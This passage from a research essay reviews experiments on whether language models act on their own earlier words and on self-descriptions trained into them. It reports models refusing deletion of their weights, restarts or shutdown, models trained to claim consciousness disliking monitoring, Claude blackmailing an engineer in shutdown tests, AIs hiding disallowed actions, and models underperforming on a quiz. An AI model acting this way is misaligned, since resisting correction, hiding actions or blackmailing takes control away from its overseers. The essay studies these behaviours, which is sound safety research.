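Simple loyalty to one's own words doesn't easily explain this result, because the model's own words supported both answers. It had just given the correct answer in the current conversation, and the note shifted it toward the one it had argued for in a session it couldn't see. On Velleman's account, I would be puzzled to learn that I had once argued for the opposite view, and I might resolve the puzzle by deciding that I'd had a point. But the note left out a much better explanation, which is that the experimenters had told the model to argue for the wrong answer. If adding that fact to the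 note removed the effect, it would suggest that models respond to what needs explaining.

Nikeghbal and colleagues compared the model's name with no name, so perhaps any named source, not just the model itself, would have made the argument more persuasive. The note might also read as a hint from the user that the first answer was wrong.

### When one's own yes leads to a no

An earlier answer can push the next one in the opposite direction. *Written Once, Read Differently* tested 22 open models on pairs of questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. It planted "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn as the answer to the first question. In many models, a planted "Yes" made "No" more likely for most of the second questions.

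An earlier "Yes" can sensibly lead to a later "No". For example, someone who has called chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But in one version of Qwen3-4B, the direction of the effect changed with the system prompt. When the prompt asked the model to answer as a random adult in an opinion survey, a planted "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for only 12% of the question pairs. When the prompt described it as a helpful assistant, the figure was 81%. The questions meant the same thing under both prompts, so consistency between the answers can't easily explain the reversal.

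The study also found that each planted answer added a pattern to the network's activity, and that one pattern was largely shared across all topics. Removing this shared pattern left at most 17% of the effect in any model. In some models, removing it also changed answers to questions asked on their own, which suggests that it partly reflects a general leaning toward yes or no. Such a leaning could affect later answers even if the model doesn't track who gave the first one. The study didn't test the effect of somebody else's "Yes", so we can't tell whether it mattered that the first answer was the model's own.

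### GPT-4o writes an essay about Putin

The dissonance experiments also test ownership, since people are supposed to revise their opinions when they can't otherwise explain something they themselves did. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral essay about the normal distribution. They then told it the next task was unrelated, asked it to ignore the essay and give its true views, and had it rate Putin on four questions. Its ratings were about one standard deviation higher after a favorable essay than after the neutral one, and lower by about the same amount after a hostile essay.

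Lehr and colleagues recognized that this could happen just because favorable text tends to be followed by more favorable text. So they ran a second experiment, with 900 runs. In half the runs, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful because they already had plenty of the other. The table shows how many standard deviations GPT-4o's ratings moved from those it gave after a neutral essay.

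| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

About three quarters of the shift appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice, and offering a choice added the rest. Differences between the essays don't seem to explain the extra shift. Claude 3.5 rated all 600 essays for quality and favorability, and controlling for these ratings barely changed the result.

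Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first experiment three times, but in some runs the user supplied the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position whether it came from the user or GPT-4o. They concluded that the model was responding to its context in general and had no dissonance to reduce.

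This is strong evidence against an ownership explanation of the first experiment. It doesn't rule out an ownership explanation of the second, because Cummins and colleagues didn't vary whether GPT-4o had a choice. They argue that small changes in a prompt often have large and strange effects on a model's output, and that nothing shows the change in choice to be different. Lehr and colleagues replied in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and they offered new data against the critics' conclusion.

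The effect of choice on GPT-4o looks odder when compared with results from people. In the 39-laboratory replication, the largest test in people, those who could refuse to write the essay did not shift significantly more than those who had little choice. GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like the people in the replication, possibly because its training data included those textbooks.

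Models can act out a famous result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people often go along with several others who give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine group task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes stating the correct length before giving the wrong one. When invented symbols replaced the lines, naming the experiment produced conformity only 39.2% of the time. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case.

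Bose didn't test dissonance, and the result doesn't establish what GPT-4o was doing. Lehr and colleagues presented the ratings as an unrelated task, and in Bose's study the unnamed version had no effect. But wording about free choice, copied from human experiments, might be enough of a clue to the experiment for some models. Researchers could easily check this by describing the choice in unfamiliar words, or by naming the experiment and seeing whether the effect grows.

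### Disowning a planted word

So far the models have mostly accepted whatever appeared in their turn, or whatever a note said was theirs, but sometimes they reject it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put an out-of-place word in a Claude model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. If the conversation is about tax returns and the planted reply is "umbrella", the model will typically apologize and call it an accident, which is correct because it never chose the word.

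The researchers then tried to get Claude Opus 4.1 to accept the planted word. They recorded the pattern of activity that represents the word and added it to the network's activity at points before the word appeared. This made the model apologize less often. Adding the same pattern after the word did not. So whether the model accepts the word depends partly on whether its earlier activity already represented that word.

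This is closer to real ownership than anything in the other experiments. A person asked "Did you mean to say that?" also tries to recall whether they had it in mind beforehand. Like people, the model can be wrong, and with "umbrella" added to its earlier activity, it accepts a word it still didn't choose.

But the model could reach the same verdict by a simpler check. The researchers point out that it must somehow estimate how likely it was to produce the word. Adding the pattern earlier may work much like adding a remark about rain to the conversation, which would make "umbrella" seem natural to say. The model could then accept likely words and apologize for unlikely ones. This wouldn't require it to care about its story, although a system that did care would need a check like this to tell its own lines from those other people had inserted.

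Disowning a statement is also a kind of repair, an alternative to changing the next act or finding a reason for the last one. The model could have learned how to apologize from people who misspeak, but it couldn't have worked out when to apologize from the transcript alone, because the visible conversation was the same whether or not the researchers had added the pattern. Only the network's internal activity differed.

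### Explanations that come afterward

Models also find reasons so easily that their explanations may be weak evidence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a game in which two models had to secretly choose an item. When the context didn't specify a choice, the researchers found no particular choice that the models could later report. When the researchers had a model draw an item at random and put the result in the conversation, the model later preferred that item in about 99% of runs.

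The models then explained the choice. If the researchers had supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the models repeated that reason. Otherwise, their explanations fitted whichever item had been drawn. The draw was random, so these explanations made sense of the choice but didn't reveal why it happened.

This resembles what happened when people lied for a dollar about a dull task and then decided it had been fun. We would also expect it from a system that merely continues text, because the most likely text after a request for an explanation is an explanation that fits the choice. So when an agent departs from its stated plan, we learn little about its motives from an explanation a user requested, and would learn more from an explanation or repair the agent offered unprompted.

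### Ownership tests that would separate the explanations

The results on ownership seem to conflict, because GPT-4o's ratings shifted whoever wrote the essay, while Gemma stuck to a visible answer only if it was supposedly Gemma's. The difference may be that an essay contains a page of reasons and loaded words, which can influence a model regardless of their author. An answer of "b" gives no reasons, so any influence it has must come from somebody having chosen it. A short plan such as "I'll run the tests first" is more like that answer than the essay. A test with short plans therefore has a fair chance of detecting an effect of ownership, but long arguments could easily hide it.

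Such a test would need a fairer comparison than Kumaran and colleagues used. The experimenters could tell an agent that the plan in its log came either from itself or from another agent with the same record of success, and keep the rest of the prompt unchanged. They should separately vary whether the plan appears in the model's turn, since *Who Flips?* suggests that a label can matter even for text from a session the model can't see.

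To test whether the model is imitating people who stand by their words, I would have it write other speakers' lines. Suppose Anna says the answer is "b", Ben says it is "a", and the model has to write Anna's final answer. If Anna sticks to her answer as firmly as the model sticks to its own when an adviser disagrees, the model is probably predicting that all speakers, itself included, stand by what they said. If the model sticks to its own answer much more firmly, that would need a further explanation, such as a motive or a habit from post-training that is specific to the Assistant.

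The dispute over GPT-4o's essays could be settled in a similar way. Cummins and colleagues showed that the model can be given a ready-made essay, so experimenters could use the same essay throughout. They would tell the model either that it wrote the essay or that a user did, and that the writer either had a choice or was under orders. If choice matters only when the model is told it wrote the essay, the result would fit dissonance theory, though a model trained on text about the theory might produce it too. If choice matters just as much when the model is told a user wrote the essay, the model is reacting to the words "freely choose" rather than to its opinion of itself.

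## What happens when a self-description is trained into the model?

The student in Lecky's book who thinks he can't spell brings that belief to every test without being reminded of it. In the ownership experiments, by contrast, the answer or essay that influenced the model was text in its context. Training can bring a model closer to the student's position. It changes the network itself, so a description can affect conversations in which nobody has stated it.

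Training also allows a demanding version of the test for whether a model acts in ways that fit its self-description but that nobody has mentioned, as when the frightened robot breaks down the door. Researchers could train a model only on descriptions of what it is, then check whether it makes choices that suit that kind of thing.

### Five answers to what "I" refers to

A language model's "I" has no obvious referent. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, gave five open models five different answers:

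- the weights, meaning the exact file of numbers that training produced
- the running instance, meaning one process and its live context
- the model family, including past and future versions
- the goal, whatever it happens to be
- the model's stable preferences

For each answer, Hao and Ho wrote 1,200 short dialogues in which a user asks about identity and the assistant replies. The replies covered what "I" refers to, what would count as the same individual, and when that individual would end. They filtered out anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention, an action, a value judgment or a claim to be conscious.

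They then asked each model to approve a change that would permanently end one of the five things. The alternatives met the team's requirements equally well, so the model had no performance-related reason to refuse. The table shows how often models refused to end the thing named in each row, averaged across the rates published for each model.

| What the change would end | Untrained models | Models that had learned to call it "I" | Models that had learned one of the other four answers |
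|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running instance | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho report increases of 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 percentage points, in the same order, and describe them as changes from the untrained models. But based on their per-model rates, the changes from the untrained models are about +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6 points. The reported increases roughly match the differences between the last two columns instead.

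The models in the last two columns had the same kind and amount of training and differed only in the description, so the gap between them is the description's effect. The comparison with untrained models shows whether resistance grew. Resistance to giving up preferences could hardly grow, since untrained models already refused 97% of the time. The other descriptions made models more willing to give up their preferences, and the preference description mostly prevented that. The flat result for goals depends on one model, gpt-oss-120b, whose untrained version gave a decision in only 9 of 64 runs. Excluding that model, refusals rise from 64% to 79%.

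Hao and Ho also asked the models which three parts of their current setup to carry over to a second deployment. Models that identified with their weights ranked their exact weights first in 90% of responses, against 5% for untrained models. Hao and Ho say that 72 of 75 comparisons across this ranking, the top-three choices and the refusals went the predicted way. But compared with the untrained models, only 15 of 25 refusal rates rose, while 7 fell and 3 stayed the same. Oddly, Gemma refused every restart before training, but only 22% of them after learning that it *was* the running instance.

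By the same comparison, resistance to the other changes fell in 14 of 20 cases. Models that identified with their family refused to have their weights deleted only 5% of the time. So training a self-description into models doesn't simply make them protective of everything about themselves, although models that identified with the running instance resisted three of the four other changes more often than before.

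### From a definition to a refusal

A model in the weights group has learned to say that it is a particular tensor (an array of numbers) and that it ends when no copy of that tensor exists. If an operator then proposes to install new weights and delete every copy of the old ones, the model can conclude that the update would end it.

To conclude that it should refuse, the model needs another premise, such as that one avoids one's own end, which the filtered dialogues didn't contain. The premise must have come from the rest of its training, perhaps helped by the word "end", which seldom describes something welcome. Anthropic argues that human-like behavior in AI assistants isn't mainly something developers have to instill, and a human-like reluctance to end would supply that premise.

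Another scenario suggests that the dialogues did more than make the model favor anything called "parameters". Hao and Ho proposed shutting the model down and deleting its parameters while another deployment took over its work. The weights group approved 74% of the time when the replacement was identical, but only 18% when it came from an unrelated series. Untrained models leaned slightly the other way (47% and 58%). Models that identified with the running instance rarely approved either plan, which fits their self-description, because both plans would end their process.

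This is still close to what the models had learned, since the dialogues said that anything with the same tensor is the same individual. Approving extra copies is further from the training, because no dialogue had said that more copies are better. Hao and Ho offered to copy the model into an environment that already had a system doing the work. On average, models that identified with something other than the running instance approved 42–53% of the time, against 15% for untrained models. Gemma changed in the opposite direction, with its approval falling from 69% to 12% or less.

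When the models could change the mix of training text for a successor, they usually increased the share that taught their own description. Models that identified with the running instance did so 69% of the time, which is hard to explain as self-protection because no successor could be the same running process. They may have preferred text similar to what they had learned from.

In all of these tests, the model chose among options in an invented situation, and Hao and Ho ran each kind of training only once. Models predict their own behavior poorly, so a refusal in a test is weak evidence of what a model would do if it controlled the files.

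The models also reasoned in writing before they chose. A model might have written "I am my weights" in its reasoning and then acted on that sentence, so that the trained description affected its choice the way a stated plan would. Or training might have produced both the claim and the refusal, without one causing the other. Resampling the sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues did with reasoning about mathematics, could show which explanation is right.

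### Claims of consciousness and reactions to a late bus

Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models to claim that they are conscious. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), the models then expressed dislike of having their reasoning monitored, sadness about shutdown, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy. They also claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of this appeared explicitly in the training text. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models, and the models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

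These preferences fit the description, but almost any reader of science fiction would also expect them from a conscious machine. They are themselves statements, so they show one kind of statement leading to another.

To see how such training affects ordinary tasks, Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded small models for human-like answers to questions such as "Do you fear death?" and compared them with models rewarded for the opposite. The human-like models were less likely to flatter the user when a question invited it, but they did worse on a test of truthfulness. Standing up to the user might suit a character with a will of its own, but one training question asked whether the model felt resistant when someone denied its opinion, which is close to training that behavior directly.

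Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) made the training less similar to the test in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one belief about oneself, such as being incapable, unlovable or worthy. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

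Wu and colleagues based their predictions on Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about the self shapes what people notice, how they explain events and whether they try. The theory underlies cognitive behavioral therapy. In a questionnaire written by clinicians, each situation had six possible replies, one for each belief. On kinds of questions left out of training, models chose the reply that matched their trained belief 31–41% of the time, up from 17%.

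Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable also did this on a factual quiz: when they could answer a question, they said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. Wu and colleagues predicted this result before testing, and it held in all five sets of models. The quiz shares little vocabulary with training text such as complaints about a bus, so it is a stricter test than taking a model that identifies with its weights and asking it about them.

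This result also resembles Lecky's poor speller more closely than anything in Velleman's survey of people does. The models performed below their ability, in keeping with an unflattering self-description, so a wish to deserve praise can't explain it. But they had learned how an incapable person reacts, which in books presumably often means saying "I don't know", and had not been persuaded that the description was true of them.

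The experiment also gives some reason to think a trained belief works differently from one described in the prompt. When Wu and colleagues put the belief in the prompt as a character description, its effect disappeared once they controlled for how similar in meaning the replies were to the training text. When they trained the belief into the models, the effect survived the same correction in nine of the ten.

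### How far Claude's character carries over

Anthropic trains descriptions of Claude's character into its models and tests whether this changes how the models behave. Some of the tests are fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced similar dilemmas and behaved well, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values. Examples in which a *user* had the dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked as well as the best of those datasets with a small fraction of the text, and they improved the model more on a broader set of tests.

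The advice contains no self-description, so it may have worked more by teaching the model reasons than by giving it a self-image. More direct evidence comes from training documents that discuss Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Kutasov and colleagues combined these documents with stories about AIs that behave admirably. After training on both, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't directly discuss such dilemmas and the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

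Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found narrow effects when they trained on cases like the test, and who measured their successes on a limited set of situations. Anthropic had used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey still lists attacks on real people and systems, and attempts to hide disallowed actions, among the recent conduct of Claude and other AI systems. Training a model on a self-description can evidently change its behavior in some situations the description never mentions, but not in others.

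Part of the reason may be that a model can learn what Claude is like without fully accepting that it is Claude. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had another name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues still found this gap in Claude Opus 4.5. On Velleman's account, a description motivates only someone who takes it as a description of themselves, so we should expect a description of Claude to lose its effect when the AI has another name. We should also expect the same result if the model is just writing a different character.

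### Working out what fits, or copying a character

These results may occur because the model infers what would make sense for something that fits its description, or because it reproduces how such characters behave in its training text.

Text about AI affects how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying how much of the training text discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about misbehaving AI led to noticeably more misaligned behavior. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Copying therefore easily explains Chua and colleagues' results, since conscious machines that want their freedom are common in fiction.

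Hao and Ho's results are harder to explain as copying, because there are probably few stories about an AI that identifies with its product line and so willingly lets someone delete its weights. But a model could have learned from many texts that people resist what they think will end them, then applied that pattern to an unusual idea of what "I" is. If copying includes this kind of generalization, it predicts nearly everything that inference does.

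Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests that much of what models learn in this way isn't specifically about themselves. They trained three models on the same reactions, but presented them as the thoughts of somebody called Sam. The belief still spread to other kinds of question, about 75–80% as far as when the reactions were the model's own replies. Judgments about Jordan, who never appeared in the training, changed about as much as the model's judgments about itself. A model that had learned only that it was itself incapable shouldn't think the same of Jordan. The models seem to have learned mostly how people in general react, with a small extra effect of 2 to 4 percentage points on judgments about whoever's reactions they had learned.

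To separate inference from copying, researchers need a character whose usual behavior conflicts with what its self-description implies. They could create one by combining Tice and colleagues' control over the training text with Hao and Ho's dialogues. Suppose they invent a machine called a dorrin, which lasts only as long as its logbook. They train one group of models on stories in which dorrins guard their logbooks, another on stories in which dorrins routinely let people burn them, and a third on no dorrin stories. They then train all three groups to say "I am a dorrin, and I end when my logbook is gone." An operator then asks each model to approve burning its logbook.

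Models that read about careless dorrins should approve if they copy characters of their own kind, and refuse if they work out what makes sense. Refusals from models that read no dorrin stories wouldn't show which explanation is right, because those models could be copying people. The careless dorrins would also have to say that they want to last, and the stories couldn't give a reason for the burning. Otherwise a model could sensibly conclude that dorrins don't mind ending, and approval would fit both explanations.
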